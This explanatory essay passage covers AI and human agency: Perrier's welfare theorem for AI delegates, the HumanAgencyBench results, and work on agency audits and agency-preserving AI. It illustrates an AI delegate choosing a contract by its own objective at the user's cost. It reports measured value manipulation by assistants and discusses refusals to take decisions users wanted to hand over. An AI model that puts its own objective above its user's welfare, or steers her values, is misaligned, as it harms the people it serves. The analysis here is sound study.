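- A delegate has its own objective, *U*, which may differ from the welfare of the person it acts for. The gap is *D* = *U* − *W*.

Perrier proves that a competitive equilibrium is still efficient if it meets further conditions. The status of every AI must be settled before trading starts. Every right that affects welfare must be priced, assigned or protected. Delegates must serve the people they act for, or a mechanism such as liability must correct the gap. Nobody may manipulate other people's beliefs or preferences without compensation or regulation, and the market must take account of whether products are what they seem. The proof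 follows the usual one: if another outcome were better for someone and worse for no one, it would cost more at current prices than everything the economy could supply. When all AI systems are tools, rights never vary and buyers can verify everything, the result reduces to the original first welfare theorem.

Suppose an AI buys Margaret a phone contract. Contract A is worth 10 to her and contract B is worth 8, but the AI's objective scores them 7 and 9, so it buys B and she loses 2. Perrier shows that such a loss can't exceed the difference between the two contracts' gaps, where a contract's gap is the AI's score minus its worth to her. The gap is 1 for B and −3 for A, so she could lose at most 4. The market for phone contracts may still clear, but that no longer shows that the outcome is efficient.

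Perrier also holds that people value autonomy intrinsically, and cites Sen among others in support. But the theorem gives no further reason to believe this, since it holds even if *r* makes no difference to anyone's welfare. Efficiency also doesn't guarantee that people keep their choices, because if rights to decide have a price, someone may sell all of hers and the result can still be efficient. The theorem compares only outcomes with the same protected rights, so we can't use it to tell whether people would be better off with more of them.

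### Testing the assistants people use

Developers can also test directly how an assistant responds to people making decisions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. One AI model wrote the requests, and another marked the answers by taking points off a perfect score.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
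|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual values instead of steering her towards, say, money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out an error the user didn't ask about | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Helping a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
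| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become, for example, the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, averaging 25.1% against 56.2% for Meta's. Newer models weren't consistently better. The latest ones from several companies asked far more clarifying questions, but Anthropic's scores for social boundaries fell from around 90% with Claude 3.5 to between 12% and 24% with Claude 4. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about today's assistants.

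Sturgeon and colleagues checked the AI marker by having 468 people assess 900 of the answers. The AI marker's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The AI's marking was about as sensible as could be expected, but people evidently disagree a lot about what supports someone's agency.

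They have good reason to disagree, because the six behaviours don't all protect the same thing. An assistant that accepts a user's love of palindromes helps her get what she wants. An assistant that won't decide whether she should leave her job makes her decide, even though each of these requests gives a reason for handing the decision over, such as stress. The refusal may be good for her if deciding is valuable in itself. But if what matters is that her preferences settle what happens, the assistant has ignored her preference to hand the decision over. Sturgeon and colleagues defend the refusal on the narrower ground that nobody should rely on current models for a major decision after one short exchange, a reason that would weaken as the models improved.

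Other work on testing is at an earlier stage. In *Balance Human Agency & AI Assistance*, a workshop paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Khoo, Ryan and colleagues turn broad principles about AI into research questions for designers. The questions cover what people consume and create, and how they learn and work. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux writes that he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

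An AI that protects people's agency can also restrict it. *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026) examines systems that prompt students to think for themselves while they work with AI. These systems may constrain them by determining when and how they should reflect. The paper concludes that the central question is who has the authority to decide how much help a student gets, and that students should keep a meaningful share of that authority. Margaret, for example, could then tell her assistant to stop asking what she wants for dinner.
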